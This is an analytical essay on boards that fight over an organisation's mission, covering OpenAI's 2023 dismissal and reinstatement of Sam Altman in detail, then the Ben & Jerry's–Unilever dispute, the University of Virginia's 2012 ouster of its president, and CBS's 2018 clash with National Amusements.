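Lawyers are less sure what directors may sacrifice for the mission when a nonprofit controls a business. LegalTech News doubts that the law would let directors serve humanity while disregarding the business's investors and employees. CLS Blue Sky Blog treats it as an open question whether destroying the company could ever be consistent with the mission. The 2023 dispute at OpenAI didn't settle these questions, because no court ruled on the dismissal and the law firm that later reviewed the former board's decision had no authority to settle them.

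State attorneys general are the main outside enforcers of a charity's mission. They can investigate a charity and ask a court to stop directors from misusing its assets. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, the leading Delaware case on nonprofit directors' duties, Attorney General Oberly was a party to a dispute over a family foundation. But attorneys general have many other responsibilities, and little reason to choose between two sincere factions that understand the mission differently. If a majority on a self-electing board expels the minority, it may therefore have no voters to answer to and no active enforcer to stop it. Allen's reasoning about votes would presumably apply more strongly to nonprofits whose members elect the directors.

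Stockholders in a public benefit corporation have votes to protect, but the law also gives its directors generous protection when they weigh profit against purpose. Under the Delaware Code, directors satisfy their duties if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it. The *Drakes Landing* decision added to this protection by freeing them from having to seek the best price in a sale.

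Directors of such a company could probably treat harm to its public purpose as a threat under the combined test. In 1985, Moore had already allowed an ordinary company's directors to consider a bid's effects on employees, customers and perhaps the community. However, directors could not justify cancelling an election by arguing that they would protect the purpose better than the people stockholders would elect. Directors who joined a board to guard a mission may find this the hardest part of the law to accept.

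Delaware made broader changes to its corporation law in March 2025. They make it easier to defend deals in which directors or controlling stockholders have a personal interest, mainly when disinterested directors or stockholders approve them. They also restrict the internal records that stockholders can demand, which could make directors' motives harder to investigate before a lawsuit. But the legislature preserved judges' power to block measures designed to prevent a change in control or in the board's membership, so directors who interfere with an election still have to justify it.

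### Permission is not victory

Directors who win in court learn that they were allowed to act, but often long after they needed to know whether their decision would hold. Unocal's directors had an answer about a month after Mesa sued, while UIP's waited around five years. Employees and investors can respond within a day, and a judge who upholds a firing can't make the staff stay. Directors can also lose in court and keep control of the company, as happened at Atlas, where they lost the argument about their powers but kept their majority.

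LegalTech News concludes that OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but that his following among employees and investors gave him "the real power". More than 90% of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned even though no court had ruled against the board.

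## What happened when OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the directors of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that they had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night, they had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four who had voted against him were leaving the board. For the next two years, outsiders knew about the dispute mainly from press reports that relied on unnamed sources. Better evidence came from a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left in 2018, in which lawyers on both sides questioned most of the participants under oath.

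These witnesses all had something at stake. Altman was a defendant. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed him, were defending their own decision. Ilya Sutskever, who had been a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, had each founded another AI company. Sutskever still owned OpenAI shares and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Their testimony is most convincing where they admit something embarrassing or where witnesses on opposite sides agree.

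### From nine directors to six

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. That business depended on Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion but had no seat on the board, according to OPB's *How OpenAI's origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (2023). Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* lists Holden Karnofsky as a director in 2018 and 2019, so some of his experience of nonprofit boards came from this one.

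The board had nine members at the start of 2023 and soon lost three. One was Reid Hoffman, whose traffic-light rule Karnofsky quotes. Another was Shivon Zilis, the mother of four of Musk's children, who left when Musk started a competing AI company. The remaining directors could not agree on replacements. Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, cites a New York Times report that the directors had been fighting for more than a year, partly over the empty seats.

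Three of the six who remained worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever, and Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair. The other three were independent: Toner, an AI policy researcher, McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. In *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz counts five of the original nine directors, not including Sutskever, as loyal to Altman. If Sutskever and the three independent directors would have voted to remove Altman at any time that year, and everyone else would have voted to keep him, then the departures gave his opponents a fragile majority.

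| Board | Votes to remove Altman | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine directors, at the start of 2023 | 4 | 5 |
| Six directors, in November 2023 | 4 | 4 |
| Six, if an ally of Altman replaced Toner | 3 | 4 |
| Eight, if the board added two allies of Altman | 4 | 5 |

There may have been fewer than five loyal directors, because Zilis testified that she had raised concerns about Altman internally. But the count of five is consistent with Sutskever's account of his timing. In a deposition on October 1, 2025, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Directors in Vincent Warther's model behave the same way, siding with the chief executive until they expect enough colleagues to join them in opposition. Sutskever could have held the same opinion of Altman all year and still acted only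 in November.

According to the Times report that Willison quotes, a senior scientist and other researchers had already gone to the board in 2021 to try to push Altman out. They gave up and left the company, and the scientist formed Anthropic, now a major rival.

### A quarrel about one seat

In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI. Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic, and told the lawyers it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to write. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. About a month later he voted with her to dismiss Altman.

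Altman's remarks to Sutskever about the article did more damage than the article itself. According to Mowshowitz, summarising an investigation by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman said that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board, but McCauley had said no such thing. The same complaint came up at the trial, according to Field and Lopatto's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (2026). Altman has come close to conceding some of this. While negotiating his return, he offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023).

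The article mattered little to OpenAI's business, but a new director in Toner's seat could have decided whether Altman kept his job. In Donaldson and colleagues' model of deadlock, seats become valuable in this way when a board is divided. The dispute began over one director's conduct, but it also became about whether the other directors could believe what Altman told them about each other. They could find out only by comparing what he had told each of them, without him present.

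### Sutskever's memo

Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. The two had not spoken often that year. Sutskever then talked to all three independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots to support his claims. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

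Sutskever sent the memo about Altman only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he worried about a leak. He said that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman would "find a way to make them disappear", according to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*. Because of this fear, Altman had no chance to answer.

Much of the memo was second-hand, so hearing Altman's side might have changed some of it. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. One section accused Altman of misreporting what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer, thought about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not asked Kwon and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. When he wrote the memo, he thought he knew whether Altman had supported a review, but he later realised he had only heard about it second-hand. He had suggested several people for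 the directors to interview but did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. Asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it "didn't occur to me".

Sutskever regretted how he had built the case against Altman, but he did not withdraw it. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. He also said he had learned of no facts that changed his view. At the trial in May 2026, he again described Altman's conduct as harmful to the company's goals, including the creation of safe AI, as Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported.

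### What the other witnesses said about Altman

Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the directors doubted Altman's honesty and thought he resisted their oversight. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* adds that Toner accused him of manipulating board processes, and that complaints from two of his senior managers had influenced the board.

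Some of her examples were about information the directors never received. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, she learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, and was not surprised, because she was used to a board that knew little. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by Hagey, describes other cases. Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. He did not mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million start-up fund. He said this was temporary and for tax reasons, according to Mowshowitz.

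McCauley, who had joined the board in 2018, said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she spoke of repeated crises and of employees who copied Altman's dishonesty. She had at first been optimistic that a nonprofit could resist pressure from investors, but this depended on executives keeping the directors informed. She also expected the stakes for AI safety to rise.

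Murati's testimony was more mixed. She said that Altman had misreported the legal department's view of a safety review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). She had also raised some of her complaints with Altman directly, in a September 2022 document about constant panic and shifting priorities. But she called her concerns "completely management related", and she wanted him to remain chief executive.

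Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He also described "a breakdown of trust" and a big difference of opinion. His account can be partly consistent with the directors', because a busy chief executive may leave out important facts or give an over-optimistic summary without meaning to deceive anyone. Directors who depend on him for information face much the same practical problem either way, although an explanation from him might have changed what they expected him to do next.

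Distrust of this kind also rules out the usual compromises. A board can ask a chief executive to spend less or hire a deputy, and then check that he has. If its complaint is that he does not report events accurately, it has to rely on his reports to find out whether he has improved. In Fearon's terms, this is a promise that the other side has no good way to enforce. The directors could still have tried a compromise, such as giving an independent person regular access to the staff.

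### A vote without warning

On November 16, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They announced the decision the next day in a short statement, writing that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications". They also removed Altman and Brockman from the board, and Brockman then resigned as president.

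Toner confirmed that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman tell their side and had not looked at their personnel files. Field and Lopatto reported that the directors had not consulted Microsoft or any other investor either. Sutskever said that "the process was rushed" and attributed this to the directors' inexperience in board matters.

The secrecy made the vote almost certain to pass and left everybody outside the boardroom unprepared. Allegro's directors also gave no warning, and their decision stood, but their chief executive, unlike Altman, had no large partner ready to hire the whole staff.

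It is less clear whether the directors hurried because they were afraid of losing their majority. They had exactly the four votes they needed, and the board had recently discussed removing one of those four directors. These circumstances suggest a motive for acting quickly, but Sutskever gave a different reason for the haste.

### Five days in November

The directors expected the company to cope with the news. Sutskever, who worked with employees every day, had not thought they would "feel strongly either way". According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley and other directors soon heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing the removal as "an evil coup".

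Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote to staff that the dismissal "took us all by surprise" and that executives had spoken to the board several times to understand the reasons for it, according to Chang (2023). Staff also learned that the cause was a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board, not malfeasance or anything to do with finances, safety or security, as Fortune (2023) reported.

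At one meeting, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. He could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no. Everybody in the room accepted the mission, but appealing to it made agreement harder because they disagreed about whether it needed this company. Skitka and colleagues' findings on moral conviction would predict this, though the account of the exchange comes from one participant's memory.

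Toner also said that a company lawyer used an "intimidation" tactic on her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam Altman incident*).

The talks about Altman's return stalled over the board's role and who should sit on it. Field describes 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree on a new arrangement. He said that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo it would not work and that they needed to prepare a "plan b". Later he offered to "just walk away" if that would help, and worried that the directors might be planning lawsuits against him. He also asked why they had spent the weekend saying they wanted him back. Murati replied that they wanted a new chief executive in place that night.

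The directors chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. They said in a statement that the dismissal was "the only path to advance and defend the mission", and that Altman's lack of transparency had prevented them from supervising the company. The statement was more specific than Friday's but still contained no examples.

Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed. Ortutay and O'Brien report that he said he was trying to save the company from destruction.

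After the directors removed Altman and Brockman, the board had four members. Even without Sutskever, the other three had a majority. They could legally keep Altman out for as long as they were willing to risk losing most of the company's staff.

### The call with Anthropic

Over the same weekend, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, though accounts of this discussion conflict. In his deposition, Sutskever said that Toner told the board about the proposal, probably on Saturday, and that the directors then had a call with Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei. Under the proposal, Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. He was "very unhappy" about the proposal and remembered the other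 directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had approached the other first.

When the deposition came out, Toner publicly denied that she had made the call happen. She also disputed that the other directors had supported a merger, according to Marketing AI Institute. In testimony that the jury saw in May 2026, she described the merger as "an option worth considering" among difficult ones, Field and Lopatto reported. Her testimony is compatible with her denial, because a director can consider a merger without supporting it. Sutskever, who strongly opposed the idea, may have taken willingness to discuss it as support.

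OpenAI's lawyer used the episode to raise doubts about Toner's independence. The lawyer asked about her past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder connected with Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. These connections are relevant to how outsiders judged the call, but they are not evidence that Toner acted for Anthropic. Both accounts agree that after dismissing Altman, the directors were looking for someone to lead OpenAI, which suggests that they had not planned far beyond the vote.

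### The settlement

The two sides reached a deal on November 21. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers also became a director. The directors had refused Altman's request for a statement clearing him of wrongdoing, according to The Star's *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023). They had also insisted on keeping D'Angelo. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, adds that the departing directors made an independent inquiry a condition of leaving.

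Altman got his job back but not everything he wanted. Fearon's argument about private information helps explain the timing of the deal. On Friday the directors believed that few employees would object, and Altman could not have known how many would follow him. By Monday night both sides had learned from the letter how much support he had, and they reached an agreement within about a day. If they had known this on Thursday, they might have settled without a dismissal, though the directors would still have distrusted Altman.

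Under the settlement, the outgoing directors also gave up their votes immediately in exchange for a promised inquiry that other people would run later. The promise was difficult to enforce because, once they had left, the directors had no formal say in how thorough the inquiry was or how much of it the public would see.

### What the law firm found

On December 8, 2023, a special committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm conducted dozens of interviews, including with executives and the old board's members and advisers, and examined more than 30,000 documents.

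The law firm WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion in removing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that their public statement on November 17 had accurately described their reasons. It also found that they had expected the removal to reduce management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The firm confirmed that the board had moved quickly, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

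According to OpenAI's summary of WilmerHale's review, the directors did not remove Altman over concerns about safety, security, finances, the speed of development, or what the company had told investors and customers. This contradicts early reports that linked the dismissal to disagreements about how fast Altman was selling AI products. But some of the directors' examples of missing or wrong information concerned safety reviews, and they could distrust Altman's account of a review without believing that the product was dangerous. The finding therefore rules out a dispute over a particular safety risk more clearly than it rules out any connection with safety.

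Taylor told reporters that the review had also concluded "that the board acted in good faith", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. The published summary does not include that phrase. His statement is still good evidence against the diagnostic version of the assumption, because Taylor led the board that replaced these directors and had just endorsed Altman, whom they had dismissed. He had little reason to praise them, although he may have wanted to end the quarrel politely. At the same event, Altman said he could have handled a dispute with a former director "with more grace and care".

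The public has only the summary, which did not explain where the loss of trust came from (Fortune, 2024). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* cites the New Yorker investigation, in which many current and former employees said they were shocked by how little OpenAI disclosed. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, the investigation also found that WilmerHale wrote no report and only briefed Taylor and Summers orally. Six people close to WilmerHale's inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency. Without the underlying evidence, outsiders cannot check how the lawyers decided that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

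### What the 2026 trial decided

Musk sued over a different issue, claiming that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit Musk had helped fund into a commercial company. After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours on May 18, 2026 to decide that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal, KTVU reported.

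Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether the directors were right to remove Altman. His dismissal came up because Musk's lawyers wanted to convince the jury that Altman was untrustworthy, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* explains. The verdict was about a filing deadline, so it doesn't show whether the jurors believed Altman or the directors.

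### Why the directors lost

Inexperience is the explanation with the most direct support, since Sutskever admitted to it and it fits WilmerHale's account of the process and the directors' expectations. Reuters reported that Sutskever also avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire the staff. But D'Angelo had experience running a company, and McCauley had spent five years on this board. The best-documented misjudgement of the employees was Sutskever's, although as chief scientist he knew them far better than a typical outside director would. Secrecy may have contributed as much as inexperience, because the directors could not test their expectations about the staff without revealing their plan.

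The directors' silence after the announcement probably turned surprise into opposition. The employees wrote in their letter that the process had undermined OpenAI's work and mission, and Murati testified that it was neither transparent nor one that "could be trusted", according to Robertson and colleagues. Mowshowitz thinks the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati, who had supplied much of their evidence. If so, they could not use their best evidence when they most needed it.

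This explanation does not fully account for Murati's behaviour. More openness might have persuaded other employees, but Murati signed the letter even though she knew much of the evidence, having provided it herself. She had also told Altman by text that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons". Toner testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" and would not tell her team how much she had influenced the decision. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati said she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). On either account, the directors had relied on a successor without making sure that she would defend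 their decision.

Many employees also owned OpenAI shares that would lose value if the company collapsed. Gwern's bibliography of the crisis includes a 2023 report that employees had an extra month to join a planned share sale. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) puts Sutskever's vested shares at $4 billion when the board dismissed Altman. Employees therefore had a financial motive, but these facts don't show how many acted on it. Sutskever had the same shares when he voted to dismiss Altman and when he signed the letter to bring him back, and he testified that he was not worried about losing them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, also signed, but she told the jury that she did so because she feared employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. The number of signatures therefore does not measure support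 for Altman. Comparing signing rates among employees with large and small shareholdings could help explain why people signed, but so many did that there may be little difference to find.

OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft best explains why the employees' anger was so powerful. Angry employees of an ordinary company have to find new jobs one by one, and many stay. Microsoft's offer allowed OpenAI's staff to leave together, keep working for Altman and continue the same research, so their threat to leave was believable even if some would never have gone. Field and Lopatto reported Nadella's testimony that he wanted to "hang onto the band". The New Guard, a newsletter, reports testimony that Microsoft never demanded Altman's return. It had no need to once the offer was public. The directors had not spoken to Microsoft before the vote, so they learned what OpenAI's most important customer and partner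 would do at the same time as their employees did.

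## Have other boards fought like this?

OpenAI's directors had the votes to dismiss Sam Altman, but not enough support outside the boardroom to make the dismissal last. Boards in different fields have had the same problem. Ben & Jerry's directors fought the ice cream maker's owner, Unilever, from 2021. The University of Virginia's board forced out its president in 2012, and directors of the broadcaster CBS tried to dilute its controlling shareholder's voting power in 2018. In each case, the directors said they were protecting the organisation.

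*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the Ben & Jerry's disputes. Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, and both Harvard scholars openly criticise the directors, so their paper is more reliable on dates and documents than on the directors' judgement. The directors' side comes mostly from court filings, and no court has tested most of their allegations.

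### Who held which powers at Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made progressive causes part of the business. By 1999 its share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, and Unilever bought it the following year. To win the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual division of power. Unilever would appoint the chief executive and control finance, operations and anything else the agreement did not expressly give to the Ben & Jerry's board. The board would have "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand.

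Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats, one of them with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine and elected their own successors. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to. They could also stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that most of the board reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand.

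These powers mostly let the Ben & Jerry's board prevent things. All the employees reported, directly or indirectly, to the chief executive, so the directors could not publish a statement on the company's website without the cooperation of somebody Unilever had appointed. The board was weak compared with OpenAI's, whose directors had full control of their company.

People on both sides nevertheless expected the arrangement to last. Unilever's chief counsel at the time said it "isn't like Unilever can run out the clock", according to the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the Ben & Jerry's Foundation and the directors filed together. Food Online (2000) reported that two board members could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement.

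### Two decades of private disputes

For about twenty years the two sides kept their disagreements out of public view. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing the ice cream plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors say they objected because the closure would conflict with the social mission, and that Unilever then kept the plant open. They also say they resisted cheaper ingredients. At times they considered suing but did not.

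The account of Waterbury comes from the board itself, but if it is accurate, the directors won an important dispute without a hard fight. Unilever only had to leave the plant alone to end it. Anyone judging the arrangement in 2020 would have had two decades of evidence that a mission-minded board and a profit-seeking owner could settle their differences quietly.

### The decision on sales in the West Bank

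The businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under licence since the late 1980s. His territory included Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank, and from about 2014 activists pressed the board to stop sales there. In July 2020 the directors told management to plan an end to sales in the settlements. According to Ben & Jerry's *First Amended Complaint* (2025), the vote was unanimous and included Unilever's appointee.

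The company removed the territories from Zinger's licence that October, but he kept selling there. Fried and Reiter say he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they live. If so, the company could not legally compromise by leaving the settlements and staying in the rest of Israel. The board could let Zinger's licence lapse and lose the whole country, or accept sales in places where it considered them wrong.

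On July 19, 2021, the company announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added, against the board's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors told NBC that this was not their position and accused Unilever of violating the acquisition agreement. Unilever said it was fully committed to Israel but acknowledged that the brand and its board were entitled to make decisions about the social mission.

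The two sides still disagree about whether this decision belonged to the board. Fried and Reiter argue that it did not. They note that the listed priorities covered areas such as sustainability, charity and food ingredients, and that the company's articles call its mission "nonpartisan". The directors say human rights have been central to the company for four decades, and cite its campaigns on migrants, refugees and racial justice. The agreement lets the mission's objectives evolve as long as they stay consistent with its history. Each side can find support in that wording, so people can disagree honestly about the board's authority, whatever they think of the conflict.

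### What the directors gained and lost

The announcement hurt Unilever. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its shares. Customers organised counter-boycotts, and investors and Zinger sued. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, but the company also published disappointing results around then, so the fall is a poor measure of what the board's decision cost. Its chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, but he had also recently failed in a large, unpopular takeover bid.

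In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by letting him sell Ben & Jerry's permanently in Israel and the West Bank and giving him rights to the Hebrew brand names. The Ben & Jerry's board had not agreed to this, and on July 1 it voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, its parent company, with Unilever's two appointees voting against (Fortune, 2022).

Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. This is mostly right, though Zinger would probably have renewed his licence and continued to sell in the West Bank even if the directors had done nothing. But they lost the power to end those sales later, because Zinger now has ownership instead of a licence that would expire.

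Zinger also did not get the English trademarks. The directors sued over the transfer and said it took away their control of the brand, so they evidently did not see the outcome as a partial success. Someone who mainly wanted the American company to have no part in the sales could have seen it that way.

They did gain something from the lawsuit. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority over the social mission and to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups, and Unilever could not unreasonably reject her choices. In 2023, Unilever also agreed to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers.

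### A settlement that did not last

The settlement led to a new dispute within months. Unilever refused to fund two organisations that Mittal had chosen, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. Unilever later rejected more of her choices. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had withheld promised payments and blocked four public statements related to Gaza. The first called for "peace and a permanent and immediate ceasefire". According to the complaint, Unilever threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members personally if Ben & Jerry's published it.

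The directors later also accused Unilever of blocking criticism of President Trump and of forcing out the chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with them. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said Stever had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

In Fearon's terms, neither side could make a promise that the other would trust. A promise to "respect" someone's authority does not settle where that authority ends, which was the original disagreement. The settlement also required both sides to agree on each donation, which gave them regular occasions to repeat the fight. A fixed payment to named charities would have left less to argue about.

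### The spin-off and the removal of the chair

Greenfield resigned in protest in September 2025, writing that the independence he and Cohen had negotiated was gone, according to Fortune (2025). That December, Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Unilever presented the split as a way to win back shareholders' confidence, and Fried and Reiter think it may also have wanted to escape the board.

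Within days of the split, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws. A new nine-year limit on service, which counted past years, disqualified Mittal and two other directors. The others had to sign Magnum's code of conduct, and three left instead of signing. By late January, six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

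The 2000 agreement let the owner remove an independent director only if most of the independent directors asked for it. Magnum says it removed nobody and only set conditions for eligibility. The directors say those conditions amount to removal. They also say in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation filing that most of those who left had served less than nine years, and that Magnum had told investors the company's governance would not change. For 25 years everyone had treated these directors as irremovable, but nobody had tested whether the owner could change the eligibility conditions.

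On August 21, 2026, Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed seven of the directors' ten claims and part of an eighth. He let them challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missing payments on their own behalf. But he ruled that they had no right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, which left them with primary responsibility for the mission but no general power to enforce it. He wrote that the provisions giving the board authority were "in tension" with those limiting the directors' power to sue (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*).

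Five days later the company named three new independent directors and said it intended to replace its charitable foundation. Cohen said the appointments were improper, while a company spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The new directors have backgrounds in civil rights, free speech, and environmental and social justice (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). They may care about the mission as much as their predecessors did, but they have less freedom to oppose the owner if it can choose the directors or change who qualifies.

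Mittal's motives are now in dispute. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) describes counterclaims in which Magnum accuses her of abusive behaviour, appointing friends to the board, and directing about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Mittal has sued for defamation, and her lawyer calls the accusations intimidation and says Unilever executives had earlier denounced some of them as slander. The directors say an audit of the foundation found no wrongdoing, but that Unilever has refused to release the report. Until a court decides, the case is only moderate evidence about how well-intentioned directors behave. But the unanimous vote in 2020 suggests the policy was not just one person's project.

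### Sixteen days at the University of Virginia

On June 10, 2012, the University of Virginia announced that its president, Teresa Sullivan, would resign after less than two years in the job. Helen Dragas, the head of its governing board, had spoken to members individually and concluded that she had the votes to remove Sullivan. Dragas and her deputy then told Sullivan, who agreed to resign. The full board had not met to discuss the decision, so members had no chance to hear each other's doubts as a group.

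Dragas said the university faced falling state support and rapid changes in technology, and needed a president who would move faster. In emails that the student newspaper later obtained, she passed around articles about online courses at rival universities. Sullivan told the board that she was an "incrementalist" and that sweeping action from the top does not work in a university. Both argued about what would be best for the institution, and no private gain to Dragas has come to light. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a sincere disagreement that became a hard fight.

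The protest grew quickly. The faculty senate declared no confidence in the board, nearly all the deans asked for Sullivan's return, donors threatened to stop giving, and a prominent computer scientist resigned. The board appointed an interim president in the early hours of June 19, but he suspended his involvement three days later. Virginia's governor, who appoints the board, then warned that he would ask every member to resign if they did not settle the matter at their next meeting. On June 26 the board, including Dragas, voted unanimously to reinstate Sullivan.

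Virginia's faculty had no equivalent of Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff, and a tenured professor can't easily move to a rival university within a week. But the board's members depended on the governor for their seats, so the protesters needed to convince only him that the dispute had to end.

If the board had asked Sullivan about online teaching before dismissing her, it might also have learned that some of the university's staff were already talking to Coursera, an online course company. The university joined Coursera that July. Knowing this would not have settled the argument about pace, but it would have removed one reason for urgency. In December the university's accreditor put it on warning over how the board had acted. Sullivan remained president until 2018.

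### CBS and its controlling shareholder

The CBS directors faced an opponent that could replace them. National Amusements, the Redstone family's holding company, owned about a tenth of CBS but had roughly 80% of the votes. It also controlled Viacom, another media company, and wanted the two to merge. A committee of CBS's independent directors decided the merger would be bad for the other shareholders and feared the Redstones would replace directors to force it through.

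On May 14, 2018, CBS and the committee asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to stop National Amusements from interfering before a board meeting three days later. At that meeting, the directors planned to give all shareholders new voting shares in proportion to what they owned. This would cut the family's votes to about a fifth of the total without reducing its economic stake.

National Amusements learned of the plan from the lawsuit, and on May 16 it changed the bylaws to require 90% of the directors to approve a dividend. The next day the judge refused to restrain National Amusements, partly because the court could still undo any later abuse. The board voted 11–3 for the dividend of new shares anyway, with only the directors linked to National Amusements against. That was 79% of the board, so the plan depended on a court finding that the new bylaw was invalid or did not apply.

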